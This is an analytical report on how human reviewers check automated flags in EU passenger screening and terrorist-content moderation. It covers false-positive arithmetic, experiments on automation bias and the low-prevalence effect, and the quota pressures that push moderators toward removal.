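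The researchers tested the codebook on posts from nine accounts on Instagram, TikTok and Reddit, published around two events in the Netherlands: the violence surrounding a football match in Amsterdam in November 2024, and the projection of a white-supremacist slogan onto a Rotterdam bridge. Coders disagreed about some indicators, and many indicators required detailed knowledge of the user's history or ideology. The researchers concluded that a universal, reliable framework was not currently feasible. The test showed that trained people using the same instructions could read the same post differently, though nine accounts are too few to measure how common such content is.

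Presumed intent seems the most dangerous of the five indicators. A moderator who already suspects a user can find hidden meanings in almost anything the user posts, and Van Ginkel and colleagues warn that coders' political and cultural backgrounds can skew their judgement. They recommend worked examples of lawful speech and a second reviewer for borderline cases.

ICCT goes further and calls human moderators indispensable for this material, arguing that machines can't interpret it reliably. It offers good evidence that the material is difficult, but weaker evidence that people handle it better than machines, because its analysis didn't test moderators and current language models on the same posts.

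### Checking the inference and checking the data

Every flag combines data with an inference from them. In a watchlist hit, the data are the booking and the alert, and the inference is that both refer to the same person. When a classifier flags a video, the data include the footage, caption and account, and the inference is that the post resembles earlier examples of terrorist content.

The reviewer has to check the data and the inference separately, because either can be wrong when the other is right. Software may wrongly link two accurate records, or correctly link two records when one is years out of date. Comparing the records more carefully will expose a bad link, but to find bad data the reviewer has to check where the information came from and how old it is. Errors are most dangerous when a flag leads to the use of force. Press reports partly blame outdated intelligence for the 2026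 American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which a later section covers.

The table sets out both kinds of check for the two invented cases that follow.

| | Passenger with a suspect's name | News clip with an armed group's flag |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's inference | The booking and the alert refer to the same person | The clip resembles terrorist propaganda |
| Identity | Do birth date, nationality and document number agree? | Whose flag is it, and who runs the account? |
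| Source | Who entered the alert, and on what evidence? | Who filmed the footage, and has anyone edited it? |
| Date | Is the alert still valid? | When did the events take place? |

### A passenger who shares a suspect's name

Yusuf Rahman has booked a flight from Istanbul to Brussels for tomorrow. The software matches his record with an alert for Youssef Rahman, whom police want for financing a terrorist group.

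The reviewer opens the hit to see what produced it. Only the names match, and only because the software treats the two spellings as equivalent. The airline also sent details from the passenger's travel document, including his nationality, birth date and passport number. The passenger was born in 1996 and the suspect in 1988. Their passport numbers differ too, though this is weaker evidence because a suspect may have more than one passport.

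An eight-year gap between the two birth dates is strong evidence only if both dates are reliable. If an informant guessed the suspect's age, or a travel agent mistyped the passenger's birth date, the gap proves little. The reviewer asks the police force that entered the alert and learns that an officer copied the suspect's birth date from his passport during an earlier arrest. The passenger's date came from a scan of his passport. She now has good reason to believe that the suspect and the passenger are different men.

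She discards the hit and writes: "Match on similar name only. Birth dates eight years apart, both taken from passports. Passport numbers differ. Nothing else in the record suggests involvement in an offence." Another officer could verify each sentence. She also notes that a spelling variant caused the match, so that the unit can check whether passengers whose names were originally written in another alphabet get more of these false hits than others.

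Suppose instead that the name, birth date, nationality and passport number all agree, and the software has found the man named in the alert. When the reviewer calls the police force, she learns that prosecutors cleared him in the spring and nobody deleted the alert. He is a false positive even though every detail matched. If she had compared only the booking and the alert, checking them carefully would have made her more confident in the wrong answer.

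A reviewer often can't see the intelligence behind an alert, especially if another country entered it. The CJEU allows units to search only databases of people and objects that are wanted or under alert, and requires authorities to use objective, non-discriminatory grounds when they add someone. The reviewer has to rely partly on authorities having followed that rule, but she can still ask who entered the alert, when, on what grounds and whether it remains in force. If nobody answers before the plane lands, an exact match with a recent alert might still support a reasonable suspicion, but a loose match on a common name would not.

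### A news clip with an armed group's flag

A 40-second clip shows armed men driving through a town under a black flag, with a voice-over in Arabic. A classifier scores it 0.91, which puts it in the moderator's queue.

The moderator speaks the narrator's dialect and hears him report that the fighters entered the town on Tuesday and that families are leaving. He doesn't praise the fighters or ask anyone to join or help them. She compares the flag with reference images, since several groups use similar ones, and finds that it belongs to an organisation on the EU's terrorist list. The classifier was therefore right to detect a terrorist group's flag, but its inference is wrong because the clip doesn't incite, solicit, threaten or instruct.

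She still has to check that the clip is what it appears to be. It carries a broadcaster's logo, but anyone can add one, so she looks for the report on the broadcaster's own site and confirms that the account is genuine. She finds that the pictures came from a video the group itself released, so she has to consider whether the broadcaster is reporting on the group's propaganda or merely passing it on. The narration identifies the source and describes the effect on residents, which points to reporting. She also checks the date. Presenting old footage as new wouldn't make the clip terrorist content, but it would cast doubt on the claim that its purpose was journalism.

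She leaves the clip up and records: "The clip shows the flag of a listed group. The account is a news broadcaster's genuine account, and the report is also on the broadcaster's website. The narration describes Tuesday's events without praise or appeal. None of the five types applies, and the purpose is journalistic." If the pictures were gory, she could add a warning screen. Van Ginkel and colleagues count a disproportionate response to correctly classified content as a kind of false positive, so the reviewer must also check the choice of measure.

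An hour later, a supporter of the group reposts the same clip with the caption "Our men are home. Message me if you want to join them." The new post solicits people to take part in a terrorist group's activities, so the moderator removes it and names that type as the reason.

She should be more careful about adding the footage to a hash database, since matching ignores context. The Dutch authority for online terrorist content has studied whether three people should verify each item before it enters such a database. According to van Ginkel and colleagues, it concluded that the number should depend on the item's complexity, and that two assessments could be enough for clear cases. Extra assessors wouldn't solve the problem here, because all three could correctly agree that the supporter's post was terrorist content and the hash would still block the news report.

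## Why rare threats produce mostly false flags

The reviewer who cleared Yusuf Rahman read the file carefully and contacted another police force. Whether she can do that for every passenger the software flags depends on how many harmless people it flags for each real suspect. If suspects are rare enough, nearly everyone flagged will be harmless, even if the software is right about almost everybody.

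### The formula

The base rate, *p*, is the share of real cases among everything screened. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct. Calculating the PPV from the base rate requires the software's detection rate, *s*, which is the share of real cases it flags, and its false-positive rate, *f*, which is the share of harmless cases it flags.

Out of *N* people screened, *pN* are real cases, and the software flags *spN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are harmless, and it flags *f*(1 − *p*)*N* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels *N*:

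PPV = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The rate *f* is the share of harmless people the software flags, which is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. If *f* is 0.1%, the software flags one in every thousand harmless people, but the share of flags that are wrong could be 10% or 99%, depending on the base rate.

### Ten million travellers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10 million travellers are real suspects, and that the software flags 90% of suspects and 0.1% of everyone else. It would produce 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct, would be about 0.9%.

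This software classifies 99.9% of travellers correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 99.999% correctly, so a vendor's claim of high accuracy means very little here. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only ten true flags and bring the PPV to 1%. Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more, but for half the flags to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless travellers.

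A flag is still a good reason to open a traveller's file, because a flagged traveller has about a 1 in 112 chance of being a suspect, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a traveller picked at random. But a 1 in 112 chance is a very poor reason to arrest someone.

Adding a reviewer who keeps 90% of the true flags and clears 95% of the false ones raises the PPV to about 14%, but she wrongly clears nine suspects. The table compares her with a colleague who accepts half of all flags unread and reviews the other half as accurately as she does.

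| | True flags kept | False flags kept | PPV | Reading time at ten minutes a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | none |
| Every flag read | 81 | about 500 | 14% | about 1,680 hours |
| Half read, half accepted unread | about 85 | about 5,250 | 1.6% | about 840 hours |

Accepting flags without reading them undoes most of the benefit of review. It keeps four or five more suspects flagged, because no reviewer can clear them by mistake, but it also keeps roughly a thousand more harmless people flagged for each of those suspects.

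Reading every flag for ten minutes takes one full-time employee about a year. At 15 seconds a flag, the same pile takes about 42 hours, or roughly a working week. Fifteen seconds might be enough to notice that two birth dates differ, but not to find out where either date came from, so a reviewer working at that speed is unlikely to clear 95% of the false flags. (The next section explains why reviewers accept flags unread even when they have time.)

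The 95% is also generous because the harmless people who reach a reviewer are the ones hardest for the software to distinguish from suspects. An agency that tests its reviewers on ordinary bookings will probably overestimate how well they do on flagged ones.

### Five out of six

Real passenger screening also produces mostly false flags, though the published figures are hard to interpret. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the CJEU said that individual review had found the match was wrong for at least five out of six people identified in 2018 and 2019.

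The Court took this from a review by the European Commission (2020). In 2018 the software flagged 0.25% of passengers and staff passed on 0.04%, so staff dropped about 84% of flagged passengers. In 2019 the figures were 0.59% and 0.11%, so staff dropped about 81%. That is just under five out of six (83%), so "at least" is slightly too strong for 2019.

The Court counted matches as incorrect when staff did not confirm them, but some of these may have been right. In a letter to the Commission, the European Data Protection Board (2021) pointed out that booking records don't necessarily contain a birth date, so a manual check may not settle whether a match is right. A confirmed match only means that the authorities had grounds to look further, and not necessarily for terrorism. The confirmed share, one in six, is therefore not the PPV for terrorists, which is probably far lower.

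The Board also applied the 2019 rates to 924 million air passengers to show how many people such small percentages can involve. It estimated that about 5.45 million people would be flagged in a year and that staff would screen out 4.4 million of them. The estimate is rough because it combines rates from one year with passenger numbers from another and may include some flights outside the system.

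### Newer counts from Germany and Belgium

German staff have recently confirmed a much larger share of hits, though some of the increase may come from a change in counting. A Bundestag paper gives 441,608 hits for 2022, of which staff passed on 87,845, or about 20%. The Bundesregierung reported 214,240 cases for 2024, of which staff passed on 42%, and the share for 2025 was 41%. The later figures count cases rather than hits, and one case can combine several hits on the same passenger and flight.

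The PPV depends heavily on what counts as a real case, as the 2025 figures show. Staff discarded about 147,000 cases, equal to 0.08% of passengers, so the German software's false-positive rate was close to the 0.1% in the invented example. Its PPV was about 45 times higher because its targets, mainly objects under alert, were much more common. The unit passed on one case for every 1,760 passengers. By the German federal government's count, officers found someone named in an arrest alert only about once for every 114,000 passengers. That is close to the example's base rate of 1 in 100,000, and it covers every crime in the system's remit, so terrorists must be rarer still.

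Belgium publishes figures specifically for terrorism. According to the Nationaal Crisiscentrum's *Jaarrapport NTTC 2024*, the annual report of the country's passenger-screening centre, the centre processed 36.3 million journeys in 2024. Its police section passed on 776 terrorism alerts, which led to 414 detailed information reports and ten arrests. The alerts' success rate is 1.3% if only arrests count, and more than half if a useful report is enough. Neither figure is a true PPV, because a report can concern someone who turns out to be harmless, and police may prefer to watch a real suspect rather than make an arrest.

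Preset criteria gave a clearer result for human trafficking and drugs. Belgian police sent airports 358 alerts about people who fitted suspicious travel patterns, and 51 of the resulting checks were positive. That is about 14%, which happens to match the careful reviewer's rate in the example, but these crimes are presumably much more common among air passengers than terrorism is.

None of these figures gives the detection rate. An agency can estimate its PPV by investigating the people it flagged, but to measure its detection rate it would also have to know how many suspects it missed.

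### Does a low PPV make screening unsuitable?

EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, argues in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* that the five-in-six figure is ample evidence that automated analysis is unsuitable for preventing terrorism and serious crime. The CJEU accepted that false positives and false negatives limit the system's suitability, but found that they don't make it unsuitable, because the software had already helped identify passengers who posed a risk.

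The Court is right that a low PPV isn't enough reason to reject a search. Doctors use cancer screening tests whose positive results are mostly wrong, because a second test does little harm compared with a missed cancer. Passenger screening is easier to defend if a false flag leads only to a few minutes of review by an analyst, and much harder if it leads to questioning or a missed flight.

The benefit is also uncertain. The European Data Protection Board examined the Commission's 13 success stories and found them too few and too vague to justify processing on this scale. In one, police arrested a fugitive on arrival from outside the EU. A routine border check would have found him anyway, so the passenger data only gave police more time to prepare.

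EDRi's *Opinion on the Passenger Name Record CJEU case* makes a narrower claim, that preset criteria wrongly label tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of innocent travellers. Germany's criteria produced only 4,615 cases in 2025. Belgium has about a fifth as many passengers, but criteria written by its two intelligence services produced 21,751 hits in 2024. The services count some results twice, however, and one person can cause several hits. Tens of thousands of false flags across the EU therefore seem plausible, but neither country reports how many of these hits were wrong. A hit that an analyst discards also does less harm than the word "label" suggests.

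### People miss what they rarely see

The hypothetical reviewer recognises 90% of the suspects in her pile, even though fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. Experiments on visual search suggest this is optimistic. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original study, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in an artificial version of airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when targets were present in 50% of trials, but 30% when they were present in only 1%.

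Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of cancer. Training doesn't remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and American airport screeners.

One cause is that people become less willing to say a target is present, which reduces false alarms as well as correct detections. They also decide sooner that there is nothing to find. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Motor errors are sometimes partly responsible too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get so used to answering "absent" that they do it too quickly.

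The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried. Making people slow down didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. The only remedy that improved detection was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms.

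If the reviewer in the example missed 30% of the real suspects, she would keep 63 of the 90 instead of 81. The experiment is comparable in prevalence, since it used 1% and 0.9% of her flags are real. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts real-world prevalence well below 1% for both cancer screening and airport baggage checks. But comparing a booking with an alert is different from searching a cluttered image. A reviewer who knows which fields to compare may be less likely to overlook something, so her miss rate may be lower than 30%.

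This error is the opposite of rubber-stamping, because the reviewer dismisses flags out of habit, including some she should keep. An agency that worries only about staff who approve everything could miss it. Careful review of mostly false flags would produce a high rejection rate, like the one in the EU's 2018 and 2019 figures, but so would careless dismissal.

### Why a moderation queue is different

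Violations of a platform's rules are much more common than terrorists on aeroplanes, especially among posts that software has already flagged. Suppose that 1% of a million posts break the rules, and that a classifier has the same detection and false-positive rates as the passenger software. It correctly flags 9,000 posts and wrongly flags 990, so the PPV rises to 90% solely because violations are more common.

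With the same skill as before, the reviewer correctly clears about 940 lawful posts but wrongly clears 900 that break the rules. Among the travellers, she correctly cleared about 9,500 harmless people and wrongly cleared nine suspects. A platform may reasonably conclude that reviewing every flag isn't worthwhile, particularly for minor violations such as spam.

Rubber-stamping is also harder to notice in this queue. If the reviewer reads every flag, about 50 lawful posts come down and the PPV is 99%. If she accepts half of them unread, about 520 lawful posts come down, but the PPV is still 94%. A manager who looks only at the PPV might think little had changed. If the low-prevalence effect carries over to moderation, which these experiments didn't test, the reviewer is also likely to miss lawful posts because they are rare in this queue.

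An average for the whole platform can also hide a category in which most flags are wrong. Suppose 1,000 clips show an armed group's banner, of which 50 are terrorist content and the rest are news, research or condemnation. A classifier that detects 90% of the terrorist clips but also flags 20% of the others produces 45 true flags and 190 false ones. The PPV for these clips is 19%, so a moderator who trusts the flags because those in the rest of her queue are usually right will be wrong about most of them.

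## Automation bias and how it differs from reasonable trust

A moderator who has seen the software's flags prove right all week has good reason to expect the next one to be right. Her trust becomes automation bias if she follows a flag despite contrary evidence that she has in front of her or could easily check. The same bias can lead her to overlook a problem because the software hasn't flagged it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that the bias can cause otherwise knowledgeable people to make obvious errors. Their cases come from Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus cockpits, and American air defence.

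### Wrong advice and missing alerts

Following wrong advice is an error of commission, as when an officer confirms the hit on Yusuf Rahman even though his screen shows two birth dates eight years apart. Failing to act because the software gave no alert is an error of omission, as when a guard watching a station camera sees a man abandon a bag and does nothing because the software hasn't marked it.

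Staff at a passenger unit never see the record of a traveller the system hasn't flagged, so they can't make an omission error about him. But reviewers can make omission errors within a flagged item. If a classifier highlights ten seconds of a video, a moderator may judge only those ten seconds and never read the caption, which asks viewers to join the group.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested both errors with 80 students in a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and students could always check it against the ordinary instruments. The students without the computer did better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), those with the computer had a far lower response rate than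 those using only the instruments.

Both groups could read the same instruments, so the difference between them is good evidence that the aid itself caused errors. It doesn't show that aids do more harm than good overall, because the experimenters chose when the aid would fail, and one that failed less often might have prevented more errors than it caused.

### Similar behaviour, different causes

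A reviewer may approve a wrong flag for reasons other than automation bias. The table lists other explanations, each with a change that should affect her decision if that explanation is right.

| | What the reviewer does | A change that should make a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Follows the flag against other evidence because a machine produced it | The same advice comes from a colleague |
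| Complacency | Stops checking a reliable system while she is busy with other work | She has fewer competing tasks |
| Anchoring | Starts from the score of 0.91 and doesn't move far enough away from it | She judges the post before she sees a score |
| Confirmation bias | Believes the flag and notices mainly what supports it | She has no opinion before she looks at the evidence |
| Selective adherence | Follows the flag because it fits a stereotype | The person flagged belongs to another group |
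| Justified reliance | Follows the flag because the system is usually right and nothing contradicts it | She finds contrary evidence |

These explanations overlap. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately, and proposed a single model in which both depend on how people allocate attention. Still, an analyst can be complacent for months without making a mistake if the software is always right, whereas automation bias shows only when the software's advice conflicts with the evidence.

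Anchoring and confirmation bias can occur without a machine, so to show that people give a machine special trust, researchers have to compare its advice with the same advice from a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, did this in three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. In the first, people read a prediction of a teacher's performance, which they were told came from either an algorithm or a human expert, together with evidence that contradicted it. Those who believed it came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it than those who believed it came from an expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in this experiment.

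The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this pattern selective adherence. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

They then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and found neither effect. They ran this study shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the design can't separate the scandal's effect from other differences between civil servants and the earlier participants.

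In passenger screening, an officer might reject most hits but accept nearly all of those on passengers with Arabic names. His overall rejection rate would look acceptable, and the pattern wouldn't be visible in any single file, as with discriminatory screening criteria.

These experiments also show that much depends on how automation bias is defined, because people can follow bad advice from a machine without trusting it more than they would trust a person. The harm to a wrongly detained passenger is the same even if the officer would have deferred just as readily to a colleague.

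### Why people stop checking

The best-documented mechanism is attention. In the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, people became complacent when they had to monitor a machine while doing manual tasks that competed for their attention. This affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't remove it. An analyst who reviews hits while answering calls from the airport is in a similar situation.

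*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a platform improves its classifier, its moderators may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

Checking also takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how extra work affected 2,784 US crowdworkers, who each checked ten greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which were wrong. Some participants only had to mark an error, while others also had to enter the correct figure. Those with the extra work missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall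 accuracy didn't fall.

So extra work made people more reluctant to disagree, whether or not disagreeing was right. A similar imbalance would arise if a moderator could approve a removal with one click but had to write a paragraph to reverse it.

The chance of a bonus for the top tenth had no clear effect on accuracy, and seeing three right or three wrong suggestions at the start had no clear effect on how people treated the rest. Their attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptics missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Because Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes rather than assigning them, the sceptics may have differed in other ways too.

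The type of error made the largest difference. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to apply the rules about which emissions count. They may have deferred to the AI on the second type, or they may not have understood the rules. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because it had no group that worked without the AI's suggestions.

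Automation bias also arises from the authority people attribute to the machine. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge 70 real disputes each between merchants and customers on the Chinese review platform Dianping. The researchers were from Fudan University, the delivery company Meituan and Virginia Tech. They gave half of the participants advice labelled as coming from AI, which they had written from the verdicts and reasons of the platform's volunteer moderators. They also altered many of the disputes slightly, for example by adding an appeal to platform rules or a link that led nowhere, to see whether this changed people's judgements.

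Without advice, five of the ten kinds of alteration moved people towards the merchant: appeals to rules, threats of punishment, offers of compensation, technical language and greater length. The advice strengthened the effect of appeals to rules but weakened the other four, and the effect of technical language was no longer statistically significant. Among people who received the advice, empty links also moved them towards the merchant. One participant found citations more trustworthy "given the verification by AI", although nobody had verified them. Li and colleagues conclude that people treated the advice as a check somebody had already completed.

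The advice in this experiment was good because it reflected the majority view of other moderators. The results show that good advice can reduce some prejudices while creating false confidence elsewhere, but they don't show how people respond to wrong advice. With only 25 people in each group and ten alterations tested, the new effect of empty links could also be due to chance.

The mechanism with the least experimental support is the personal risk of overruling the machine. If an officer clears a passenger who later carries out an attack, the officer is responsible for that decision. If he confirms a false hit, he can blame the software, and the passenger may never learn why the police stopped him. None of these experiments put anyone's job or reputation at risk in this way.

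The nearest evidence comes from Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who tested pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and it may exist because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. Telling reviewers that they are responsible is therefore unlikely to be enough.

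Some of these pilots also described cues they had expected to see but that were never there. Similarly, a reviewer who writes "birth dates checked" may sincerely believe it and be mistaken.

### When the machine is usually right

The main objection to worrying about automation bias is that deferring to the software can be rational. If the software is right more often than the reviewer, she will make fewer mistakes by agreeing with it than by relying on her own judgment.

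In *Confirmation bias*, for example, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 online participants four difficult two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed, then questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. If they had copied the answers the model gave when researchers asked it directly, they would have scored 75%.

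The objection is correct about a reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad. Let *q* be the share of the machine's advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice she follows, and *b* the share of wrong advice she follows. In a yes-or-no decision she is right if she follows right advice or rejects wrong advice, so her accuracy is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)

If she always agrees, *a* and *b* are both 1 and her accuracy is *q*, the same as the machine's. Suppose *q* is 90% and she agrees with a random 80% of its advice. Her accuracy falls to 74%, because she rejects far more right advice than wrong. As long as *a* equals *b* and the machine is right more than half the time, always agreeing is the best she can do. But then she corrects no errors, so the agency can't justify her role by saying that she does.

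A useful reviewer therefore follows right advice more often than wrong advice. Her overall rate of agreement with the system can't show whether she does this. Neither can her trust in the system, since she may trust it a great deal and still reject a particular flag.

Suppose 90% of the flags in her queue are correct, so the odds that any one of them is right are 9 to 1. She then discovers that a flagged clip comes from a broadcaster's genuine news report. If this is 20 times as likely when a flag is wrong as when it is correct, the odds fall to 9 to 20, or a 31% chance that the flag is right. Ignoring this evidence because the software is usually right would be automation bias.

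How far a reviewer can reasonably trust the software's flags depends on the share of them that are correct, which can be far below the software's overall accuracy when real cases are rare.

Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment passed the test, though not by much. The odds they gave to the model's answer rose about 4.5-fold on average when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong (1.51 and 0.80 in log-odds). Some of their success came from the model's replies. In 72 conversations, the participant finished with the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and stuck with it. In another 40, the participant noticed a contradiction in the model's replies, worked out the answer from them, or both. Catching contradictions would be much less useful against a model that was consistently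 wrong.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, offer a clearer test in a task closer to moderation. They asked 450 people in Germany to find illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and report them under the correct provision of German criminal law. One group received a single AI suggestion with a short reason, another saw AI arguments for and against several provisions, and a third group had no AI help. Everyone with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

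| | Chose the right provision when the advice was right | Chose the right provision when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

People shown a single suggestion followed it 86.7% of the time when it was right and at most 54% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of at least 33 percentage points. Among people shown arguments on both sides, the gap was at least 56 points, even though the researchers had made the arguments for the wrong provision stronger. This group was slightly less accurate when the advice was right, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They also took longer, a median of about 236 seconds per decision compared with 204.

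Wrong advice did the most damage when it was nearly right, for example when the AI suggested the provision on public incitement to crime instead of the one on incitement to hatred. People more easily rejected a provision that had nothing to do with the post. A terrorism classifier's mistakes are often harder to reject because a news clip about an armed group looks much like the group's own propaganda.

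Participants also had to explain their reports. Trained assessors rated these explanations about equally good whether the AI's advice had been right or wrong. An auditor who read only the written explanations would have had trouble telling which participants the AI had misled.

A reviewer who follows right advice more often than wrong advice can still be less accurate than the machine. If the machine's accuracy, *q*, is 90%, and she follows 90% of its right advice and half of its wrong advice, her accuracy is 86%. In every hundred cases, she corrects five errors but introduces nine. Her review may still be worthwhile if the errors she corrects are wrongful arrests and the ones she introduces only send a file back for another look.

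A reviewer who wrongly overrides a machine can also cause deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for unjustified distrust of a machine.

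### Checking after seeing the answer

Asking reviewers to do more research may only make them more confident in the AI. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer and reasoning from GPT-4, then were asked to do about 20 minutes of online research. The research left them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a group that could earn $15 per correct answer on most of the questions.

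Recchia and colleagues think people may have found evidence for one of the model's claims and treated it as evidence for the model's conclusion. A moderator would make the same mistake with the news clip described earlier if confirming whose flag it showed made her more confident that the clip was terrorist content.

The freelancers still used their own judgment, since they moved further towards right answers than wrong ones. But the advice helped them little. They answered 73% or 74% of the questions correctly, depending on whether they also received research questions written by the model. Ten people who did the research without seeing the model's answer averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 of the others. This group was very small and two of its members did very badly, so the result only hints that seeing the answer first keeps capable people from doing their best work.

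### From volunteers to analysts and moderators

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers who had little knowledge of the subject or stake in the outcome. Trained reviewers might do better, and there is some evidence that they do in security.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft in an imaginary military scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore increase reviewers' trust faster than it improves their judgement,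 though the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Their training may be the reason, but the researchers acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were all American volunteers, while the public sample came from nine countries and had taken the test at least two years earlier, when fewer people had used AI chatbots. Cadets are also not yet officers, and a survey of about 12 minutes is very different from working a night shift.

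Other evidence suggests that expertise offers limited protection against automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. Wrong AI recommendations have also made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience.

Knowledge probably helps most with errors that lay participants couldn't recognise. A moderator who has applied the rules on terrorist content for a year should catch far more than 31% of rule-based mistakes. Her knowledge is less likely to help when she is tired or busy, or when she has to judge coded language from a subculture she doesn't know.

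The numbers from these experiments won't transfer to real work, because the researchers decided how often the advice would be wrong. It was wrong for a quarter of the cases in Recchia and colleagues' experiments, half of the illegal posts in Sekwenz and colleagues', and four of the seven figures that Beck and colleagues scored. In a moderator's work, at most one flag in ten may be wrong, and if consistent accuracy makes people less careful, the experiments may underestimate her automation bias. They may overestimate the bias of an officer who discards most of the software's hits, because he has learned to distrust it.

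## How review fails in content moderation

Moderators may have only 10 to 20 seconds to decide whether a flagged post is terrorist content, according to people FRA interviewed. Participants in the German experiment on reporting illegal posts typically took more than three minutes per decision. They also had to pick a provision of criminal law, but the moderators' question is hardly easier.

### Seconds, quotas and the "Remove" button

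FRA staff interviewed the 62 people between July 2024 and January 2025, for about 90 minutes on average. Some worked for the authorities that apply the Terrorist Content Regulation, some for platforms and other hosting companies, and the rest were academics or members of civil-society groups, including people with experience of moderation work. FRA promised them and their organisations anonymity, so nobody outside FRA can tell which companies the figure of 10 to 20 seconds fits. The figure is an informed description rather than a measurement, and FRA doesn't claim that its findings represent the whole EU or industry.

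At 15 seconds an item, a moderator decides 240 items an hour. The invented news clip with the armed group's flag lasted 40 seconds, so she would have to judge it before it ended, with no time to look for the report on the broadcaster's website. Interviewees thought 15 seconds might be enough for simple cases, but not for a post that depends on local context or an unfamiliar dialect.

Posts that authorities report go straight to a company's in-house specialists, but software flags the overwhelming majority of flagged posts, and those go to frontline moderators, who increasingly work for outside contractors. These moderators must process a set number of items and can pass only a limited number of doubtful cases to in-house teams. One interviewee described a moderator who could escalate only one case in an hour. If just 1% of her 240 items were doubtful, she would have two or three such cases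 and would have to decide the rest herself. According to the interviewee, she will click "Remove" and move on, "because that's the safer thing".

Training makes these guesses worse. At large platforms, it usually covers only the obvious signs of terrorism and leaves out the cultural and religious details that help moderators recognise lawful speech. Detailed internal guidance may exist only in English, even for people who moderate in other languages. A frontline moderator may have formal authority to reject a flag but lack the time, information and competence to use it.

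Companies have a similar reason to prefer removal. One interviewee said that a platform runs a legal risk if it censors too little but none if it censors too much. An authority can declare a platform "exposed to terrorist content" after as few as two removal orders within a year, and oblige it to take further measures. Some officials disagreed, arguing that a platform's business model discourages excessive removal. Even if they are right about companies, their argument may not apply to moderators, since a contractor's employee who is behind on her quota gains nothing from the advertising around a post she leaves up.

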